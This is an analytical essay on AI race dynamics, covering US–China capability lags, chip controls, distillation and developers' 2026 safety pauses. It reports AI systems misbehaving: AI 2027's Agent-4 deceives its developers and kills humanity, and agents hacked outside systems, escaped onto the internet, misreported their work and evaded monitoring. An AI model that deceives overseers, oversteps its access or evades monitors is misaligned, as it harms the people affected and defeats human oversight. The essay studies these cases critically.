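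War games are better at revealing moves that a simple model leaves out. A team can steal an AI model, pass a law, lie about its progress or ask a rival's government for help. If players repeatedly erase a lead that is secure in the simple model, that is a good reason to doubt the model, even if there are too few games to estimate how often this would happen.

### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an AI race month by month. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose assumptions Gan used in his models. The scenario is partly a product of war games, since the group ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing it.

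The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its research, and Chinese spies steal one of its models in early 2027. By October, DeepCent is about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

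In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, largely because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. The American and Chinese systems eventually reach a false peace agreement, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside safety researchers, confirms that the system has been deceiving them and shuts it down. It goes back to an older model and builds new ones that reason in plain English, which makes them easier to check. This takes time that OpenBrain could have spent staying ahead. To keep China from winning, the US government merges the leading American projects and gives OpenBrain their computing power. The United States later makes a deal with China, and humanity survives, but a small committee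 controls the world's most powerful technology.

The two endings of the story differ because two people vote differently. The lead is the same length in both, so the story can't show that a longer lead would have saved anyone. It does describe how a leader with very little time might still pause. OpenBrain can give up some of its research lead because it is much further ahead in computing power than in research, as Parrack thinks the United States is.

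The slowdown ending also depends on a lot of luck. The researchers have to catch Agent-4 in time, and a few months of extra work has to be enough to build a trustworthy system. If alignment took five years, slowing down would use up the lead and leave the problem unsolved. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they didn't endorse many of the choices in this ending and that it made optimistic technical assumptions.

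Writing a scenario like this can expose a gap in an argument, because the writers have to explain what happens next, including where the computing power comes from and why China doesn't attack during the pause. But they choose both the problem and the solution. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could write an equally consistent story in which the race ends well, and someone who expects preventive war could write one in which the slowdown ends in a missile attack.

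Kokotajlo's group has revised its forecasts since the scenario came out, when his median estimate for AI of general human ability was already 2028. In December 2025 the group published a new model, which it used to forecast the full automation of coding several years later than it had before, and it has continued to revise its estimates. A later date would give researchers longer to prepare, but it wouldn't by itself lengthen anyone's lead. A two-month lead could not cover the group's proposed five-year pause, which relies on the United States and China stopping together.

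## How large AI leads are and what it costs to keep them

The leading AI companies are usually only weeks apart, while the best American models are roughly half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. Neither lead is close to the two years that Aschenbrenner and Amodei have in mind. The American lead would be about twice as long if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models.

### Weeks between companies

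The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median time in first place was about seven weeks.

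When a rival's model takes the lead, the time the previous model spent on top equals its lead, at least by release dates, because that is how long a competitor took to reach its level. But a company can also surpass its own model. OpenAI's o3-pro comes straight after its o3 in Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, so some companies have led for longer than their individual models did. Even so, a typical lead between companies is far too short to cover a six-month repair.

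### Months between countries

Epoch AI measures China's lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding how long ago the best American model last scored the same or less. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Between 2023 and late 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The lag peaked in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

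The scores from December 2025 show how the method works. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. American models had last been at about that level in April, before OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8, so the lag was eight months. The best American model in December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, which was 8.7 points higher than Qwen3-Max. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8.7 points takes about seven and a half months.

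Points and months don't always agree so well, because models arrive in jumps. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points but only four months, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. But OpenAI's best score rose by about 7.5 points in the four and a half months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so a short lag at that time was a large gap in capability. (Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these figures are also a rough guide to China's position.)

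Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a much smaller figure, 2.7%, and Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that China had nearly closed the gap. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on Arena and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview scored 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower score.

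That percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%, though nobody's vote would have changed. The 39-point gap is meaningful because, under the usual formula for such ratings, it implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Even that narrow advantage could take months to close. If the best score rose by 80 points a year, for example, 39 points would be about six months of progress.

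The Next Web also reports that American and Chinese models have swapped the Arena lead several times since early 2025, while an American model has led Epoch's index throughout. Arena measures which answers people like, while Epoch's index mostly measures which problems a model can solve. A model can therefore rank high on Arena and still be well behind at difficult research or programming.

By November 2026, the gap looked wider on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47, or 28% lower, for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of the difference may come from tests that Artificial Analysis had just added, on which Chinese models did slightly worse. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, a leading Chinese model,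 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

People in American politics give similar figures. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China lagged by "several months or more". These are an official's and an expert's judgements, not the results of government tests.

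All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the laggard's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. A leader that wants to pause needs to know the second figure, which is a forecast that depends on how many chips and researchers the laggard will have. If China is seven months behind today and its supply of chips shrinks, it could need a year to catch up.

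American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, which adds to the uncertainty. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would make it about nine months. This is one writer's estimate, and outsiders have no good way to check it.

### How far behind China would be on its own

ChinaTalk's article estimates that China is six or seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow them. It calls this "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort.

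The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which on past trends should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then estimates that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The evidence for this second figure is scarce, and some of it comes from experiments in which DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into other models.

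The conversion from computing power to months is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's rule that ten times the computing power gives a lead of one to two years would turn a 16-fold advantage into a lead of 14 to 29 months. If that is closer to the truth, China must be recovering more than 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects so too, because distillation is only one way to benefit from following the leader. A laggard can also wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

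Chinese developers might instead keep up by using their chips more efficiently. But ChinaTalk doubts that they find new methods faster than American developers, who can run far more experiments. Epoch AI points out that developers with little computing power could take the lead only with better algorithms or data of their own. Copying other developers' innovations and training on their models mainly help with catching up. A developer that relies on these two methods can therefore stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to pass.

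### What a slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, American companies keep building models at the same speed but hold each one back for an extra six months to test it. Suppose that the best American model is nine months ahead of China and the best released one is seven months ahead. The effect of the delay depends on how much progress China loses by having to wait for new models to learn from:

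| Release policy | Progress China loses | Lead of the best American model | Lead of the best released American model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now | None | 9 months | 7 months |
| Six-month delay | None | 9 months | 1 month |
| Six-month delay | 3 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Six-month delay | 6 months | 15 months | 7 months |

If distillation is worth about six months to China, as ChinaTalk supposes, a six-month delay could set China back about as much as it sets back American customers. ChinaTalk concludes that the delay would probably preserve the true American lead and might even widen it.

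Delaying a release helps protect the public from untested models, but it doesn't reduce the dangers of running a model inside the company. Spies can also steal a model before its release. A longer wait between building and releasing a model also makes it easier to race in secret, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make it impossible for two firms to keep pacing.

*El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA*, an article in the Spanish-language American newspaper La Opinión, objects that the losses from a delay compound. If a company holds a model back for six months, its rivals gain users, data and revenue as well as time, and can spend the money on their next models. ChinaTalk agrees that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. The objection is stronger when one company delays alone, because its customers can switch to another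 American company the same day.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, a rule limits the resources that American companies can use, such as computing power. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company can give up a large share and lose only a little ground. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and gives 13 months, so each halving of American computing power would eventually cost about three and a quarter months:

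| Computing power the US gives up | Remaining advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting halves it | Lead if drafting removes 6.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 25% | 12 times | 11.7 months | 5.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

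Drafting, in which a laggard copies the leader, probably removes a share of the lead rather than a fixed number of months, because the laggard has less to copy as it gets closer. If so, the United States could give up half its computing power and keep three-quarters of its lead. ChinaTalk also expects limits of this kind to reduce the lead without eliminating it.

These figures assume that China's computing power stays spread among several developers. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China instead puts 10% of the world's computing power into a single national project, while the largest American developer has 15% to 20%. By the same conversion, that advantage of one and a half to two times would give the American developer a lead of only two or three months, even before accounting for drafting. The scenario is deliberately cautious about America's position, but it shows that a country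 can have far more computing power in total and still have no developer that is far ahead.

### What safety measures cost

Most safety rules would use far less computing power than this. In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of the main American proposals, which would make companies publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at about $5 million and $15 million. Similar work might cost OpenAI $25 million, or a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected it to spend on training GPT-6.

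People who work at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the true cost to about 1% of the cost of training. He allowed another 1% for the next likely demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If training costs 2% more, a tenfold advantage in computing power becomes a 9.8-fold one. He equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the lead would shrink by three to six days.

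Alexander considers the objection that each rule might add 10% to the cost of training instead of 1%, and that there might be ten of them. Training would then cost twice as much and the advantage would fall to fivefold, shortening the lead by about four to seven months. He replies that anyone who worries about losses of this size should worry more about selling advanced chips to China, which could cut the advantage to about twofold. That would shorten the lead by roughly 8 to 17 months. This is a good argument about priorities, but safety rules this expensive would still shorten the lead by months.

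He also argues that safety rules could lengthen the lead. For example, California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models, and better protection not only contains dangerous AI but also keeps out spies.

The estimate's main weakness is that it measures safety in money. Supporters of a long lead usually want it for something that takes time, such as Aschenbrenner's six-month wait. That wait would use most or all of the present American lead, however little it cost. By contrast, moving a quarter of American computing power to safety research would use only about 1.3 months of a 13-month lead, because development could continue at the same time. A country with a short lead can therefore stay ahead while doing a lot of safety research, but not if it halts development for long.

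A company that acts alone has a much smaller lead to give up. If it has the same computing power as its closest rival, moving a quarter of it to safety would eventually set the company back by the same 1.3 months, or nearly six weeks, which is most of a typical seven-week lead. If all the companies did this together, none would lose ground to the others.

### Gaining a lead by moving faster

A developer can try to lengthen its lead by speeding up. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this defeats the purpose, because racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability.

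If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it in safety work, before a more dangerous one replaces it. For example, if a generation would normally last 12 months and the safety work on it takes nine, racing leaves only six months, which is too short to finish the work. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

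Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only to a developer that is able to stop. They use a simple model by Joe Carlsmith in which a developer is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range its safety methods can handle, much like Fudenberg and Koh's rising threshold. Tests can show that a new system is about to leave this range, but they help little if competition prevents the developer from holding the system back.

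They also give the best reply, which is that safety research depends on progress in AI. Researchers can't be sure that what they learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones, and strong systems may be able to do much of the research. If so, a slower pace would also delay safety work. A leader might do best to hurry through the early stages, then use its lead to slow down once its systems are capable enough to help with safety research.

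This is a good reason to save a lead for later, but it doesn't justify racing throughout. Arriving early doesn't make a system of a given ability better at safety research, so if development stays twice as fast, researchers get half as much time with it. To give them more time, the leader has to slow down once its systems become useful for that research, and by then its rivals may be racing too. Its lead may also be smaller than it expected. If rivals recover half of any advantage by following the leader, a leader that gains four months by hurrying keeps two months.

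Speed doesn't help much with work that depends on people and institutions, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the examples of passing laws and reaching an agreement with China that would remove the loser's motive for a preventive war. Both take time and require a degree of openness that a race discourages.

### Restricting a rival's chips

A leader can also try to slow its rival down. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. But while the controls were in force, China's lag on Epoch's index fell from 14 months in May 2024 to eight months at the end of 2025.

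That doesn't prove the controls failed, because the lag might have been even shorter without them. Chinese developers also found ways around them. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* explains that controls limit a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with too few chips can still gather enough to train one excellent model, but it will struggle to train many or to serve them to millions of customers. Comparing each country's best model doesn't measure that disadvantage.

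A stricter test began in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The Institute for Progress puts rented chips at nearly a quarter and smuggled chips at a further fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

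ChinaTalk calculates that each 10% of this rented computing power that the rule blocks will delay China's supply for advanced training by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title would therefore require the rule to block roughly half of it. The lead in capability would probably grow by less, since China could still distil or steal models. Enforcement is also doubtful. The rule exempts content recommendation systems, and a company that appears to be ByteDance, TikTok's owner, provides 69% of the revenue of the firm that runs the two largest sites in Malaysia's main data-centre region.

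There are early signs that US curbs on overseas computing could slow Chinese AI developers. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. According to Mint, Tencent's president told analysts that training of the company's models would slow. Tom's Hardware reports that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months.

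It is too early to attribute all of this to the chip rule. American companies were cracking down on distillation at the same time, and Chan told Lin that the crackdown would affect Chinese companies sooner than the chip rule, because they use distilled data to improve existing models between major releases. The loss of rented chips matters more for the large training runs behind the next generation of models. The controls may also backfire in the long run. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that they could speed up China's move to its own chips, a change that would be hard to reverse.

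### Stopping distillation and theft

The Institute for Progress's figures suggest that American companies would double their lead from 6.5 months to 13 if they could end distillation completely. That is just within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. But a simple ban on the technique would harm legitimate users. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that developers often distil their own models to make smaller versions, and that some, including OpenAI, sell tools for this.

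Companies instead try to detect rivals that distil without permission, and they hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Both companies gain from appearing well protected, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

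There are already some ways around the barriers to copying leading AI models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, a customer can see each action the model takes even if its reasoning is hidden, and can run tests to check whether the code works. Programming is also where China seems to have benefited most from the leader's work, and it is the skill an AI system would need most to help build its successor.

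Theft may be harder to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of security, where only the fifth would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Most observers place AI companies at the second or third level, and a company can't reach the fourth or fifth with a few months of quick fixes.

Ending distillation would add more to the American lead than to the time American companies could pause before China caught up. By the Institute for Progress's figures, China's own computing power would bring it to today's American level in about 13 months without distillation. If American companies stopped now, China could still distill their models at first, so it would need between 6.5 and 13 months to catch up. Gan roughly estimated 12 months for a similar gap. If that is about right, American companies could already pause for almost as long as they could if nobody distilled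 their models. Ending distillation would still give everyone more time to prepare before China had equally dangerous models.

### How long a lead is long enough

Officials may not feel far enough ahead to slow down, however large the measured lead is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be to slow down. Many wanted a longer lead so the country would be more comfortable with a slowdown, but nobody had a clear answer.

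Qian thinks this is because people keep adding China's other strengths to the comparison. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI, and a slowdown wouldn't change this. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still working at one in 2025, though people worry that Chinese researchers are going home. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

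Some of the other strengths matter, such as the ability to adopt AI quickly, but a government could set a target for its lead by first deciding how it would use the time. A lead of six or seven months is already long enough for one three-month halt, but a six-month halt would leave almost no margin for error.

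## What AI developers did when ahead and when behind

If a larger lead makes a race safer, developers should test for longer and pause more often when they are well ahead than when rivals are close. OpenAI's record up to 2025 roughly fits this pattern. It spent about six months making GPT-4 safer when it had a clear lead, and reportedly gave some testers only days once rivals were close. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training while they were nearly level, each after its own AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

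### Promises that depend on rivals

Under Anthropic's current rules, whether the company pauses depends partly on its lead over competitors. In September 2023, it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, though it could always revise the policy. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

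The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay if necessary |
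| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If a careless rival is close behind, neither of the first two promises applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but doesn't commit to one. Its reason is that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this hasn't happened yet.

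The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about rivals that keep their best models secret. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research. The first promise therefore concerns Anthropic's plans for a future lead and isn't evidence of what the company has done with one so far.

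Anthropic's written commitments were stricter when it was behind than when it was ahead, which fits poorly with the claim that a larger lead makes a race safer. It made the stricter promise in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, and withdrew it in early 2026, about when its Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of the best Chinese models on Arena. The promise may have been easy to make in 2023, when the systems that would have triggered a pause seemed far away, and harder to keep as they got closer.

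When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

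OpenAI could still use this clause while in the lead, because a developer well behind it could release something dangerous. Similarly, players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment responded more to a rival's unsafe choice than to a one-step lead.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause alone. No company has offered to pause first. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have supported the option of a pause in principle. But the institute points out that they would stop only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms.

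### From months of testing to days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. GPT-4 then led for about a year, so this is the clearest case of a leader that did not rush its release. But OpenAI couldn't have known during those months how long its lead would last. The public had also been able to use an early version through Microsoft's Bing search engine for five weeks before the official release.

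In 2024 OpenAI gave outside testers about six weeks of access to its first o1 models, from early August to mid-September. These were the first widely available models that reasoned at length before answering, so OpenAI had a head start in an important new technique. It still tested them for much less time than it had tested GPT-4.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had previously taken months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. By then most leads lasted only weeks, so the timing of the drop in testing fits the claim that a larger lead makes a race safer.

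These periods aren't directly comparable, because the six months for GPT-4 included work to improve the model, while the days in 2025 were the time that some testers had to examine one. By 2025, OpenAI could also improve a model without a major new training run, so each release was often a smaller step, and it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. It also had a hugely popular product, whereas few customers were waiting for its next model before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

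More frequent releases can make testing look shorter than it is. A developer that tests four models a year for six weeks each does about as much testing as one that tests a single model for six months. But short tests can miss faults that take longer to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

Longer testing doesn't necessarily find the worst faults. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules. A developer with a long lead might spend months on the wrong tests and still miss the danger.

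### A leader that held back its best model

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The Future of Life Institute describes the model's hacking ability as unprecedented. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser, and could write programs to exploit them, sometimes for $50 or less a run.

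This case fits the claim best of all those in 2026. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in a dangerous capability, and it gave up sales to limit the harm. From early April, it also moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this as a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. A company that feared losing its lead within weeks might have kept those engineers on its products.

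Anthropic could keep developing stronger models during the limited release, which didn't last long. In June the company released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds, so this restriction was the government's decision rather than the company's.

Anthropic may also have acted because the model was dangerous, regardless of its lead. These two explanations are hard to separate because the leader usually reaches a dangerous capability first. Looking at what the next developer does when it reaches the same capability can help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI gave only a handful of partners access to the most advanced hacking abilities of its Astra model when it judged that the model had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own framework.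 OpenAI made a similar choice even though it wasn't first, which suggests that the capability mattered more than the lead.

OpenAI may have found that choice easier, though, because Anthropic, the leader, had already restricted a powerful model, so doing the same would not look unusually timid to customers. If so, a careful leader can improve safety beyond its own systems, but a careless one could just as easily worsen it.

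### Pauses in a close race

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

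A worrying test result led to a separate delay. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI followed its written rule here even though it had close rivals.

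Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in which its models got into real computer systems without permission, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

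In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests had found safety and alignment problems.

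| Start | Developer | What it held back | What came first | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | Evidence of hacking ability | It released a successor with more safeguards in June |
| July | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | A cyberattack by its agents | Training resumed after two weeks, and the largest run started on 28 August |
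| July or August | Anthropic | Riskier training and cybersecurity tests | Unauthorised access by its models | Most of the training had resumed by the end of August |
| August | OpenAI | Parts of the work on Astra | A worrying test result | It cleared Astra for release on 1 September |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A model's escape onto the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |
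| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI and Anthropic were each other's closest rivals throughout, and neither had a lead close to two years. These pauses happened anyway, so close competition doesn't make caution impossible. In every case, the developer stopped after an accident or a test result, and none of the accounts mentions a lead as the reason.

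The pauses were also expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That is much more than the 1% or 2% that Scott Alexander expected the main American safety proposals to add to training costs, though the two percentages have different bases. OpenAI's spending suggests that after a serious accident, a developer may accept precautions that would have seemed excessive a year earlier.

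Meta, whose models have trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also delayed a model. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns for delaying a model in its Muse series, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. If a larger lead makes it easier to be cautious, a company that is behind should find such a delay hardest. But Meta's own statement is the only evidence outsiders have for its reason, and a company that is behind also gains less from releasing a model that its rivals have already beaten.

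### What made them stop

Public pressure seems unlikely to have been the immediate cause of the summer pauses, because both companies announced them only after they had begun. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and Anthropic described its own on 31 August. Neither could have hoped for praise while the public didn't know about its pause. But both must have expected news of the break-ins to spread, and they had reason to fear that more break-ins would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new rules. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

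The government also put pressure on developers. After the order against Fable 5 in June, any developer knew that officials might block a model they considered dangerous. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. A developer might delay a release by a few weeks to avoid a longer ban.

Commercial and safety reasons are hardest to separate in OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done. These faults could be dangerous in a powerful system, but they also make a bad product, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and describes its work poorly. OpenAI was already selling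 GPT-6 Astra, so customers still had a model to use when it cancelled the update. The replacement came two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled model was due, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release it.

Competition may still have affected how long the pauses lasted. The September pause took only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both of OpenAI's training pauses were much shorter than a typical seven-week lead, and no developer stopped for close to the six months that Aschenbrenner and Amodei discuss. This pattern would fit a weaker form of the claim, in which a developer stops because of accidents and its lead limits how long it can stop. But the pauses may also have been short because the repairs were quick.

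During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. This supports the assumption that developers can use extra time to improve safety, at least when the problem is a security flaw that engineers can find and fix.

The repairs may not have been complete. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

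The models released after the delays had mixed safety results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models the company released in November did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault.

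GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, but didn't wait for every measure of safety to improve. The release came a few days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, though there is no evidence that the listing determined the date.

A joint pause would have hurt each company less than pausing alone, but competition law may prevent one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking that law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The White House accord of September 2026 says that companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, which could give them some legal protection, according to the newsletter. Until developers can coordinate without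 legal risk, they will mostly have to pause alone, which is when a lead matters most.

### Safety ratings of leaders and laggards

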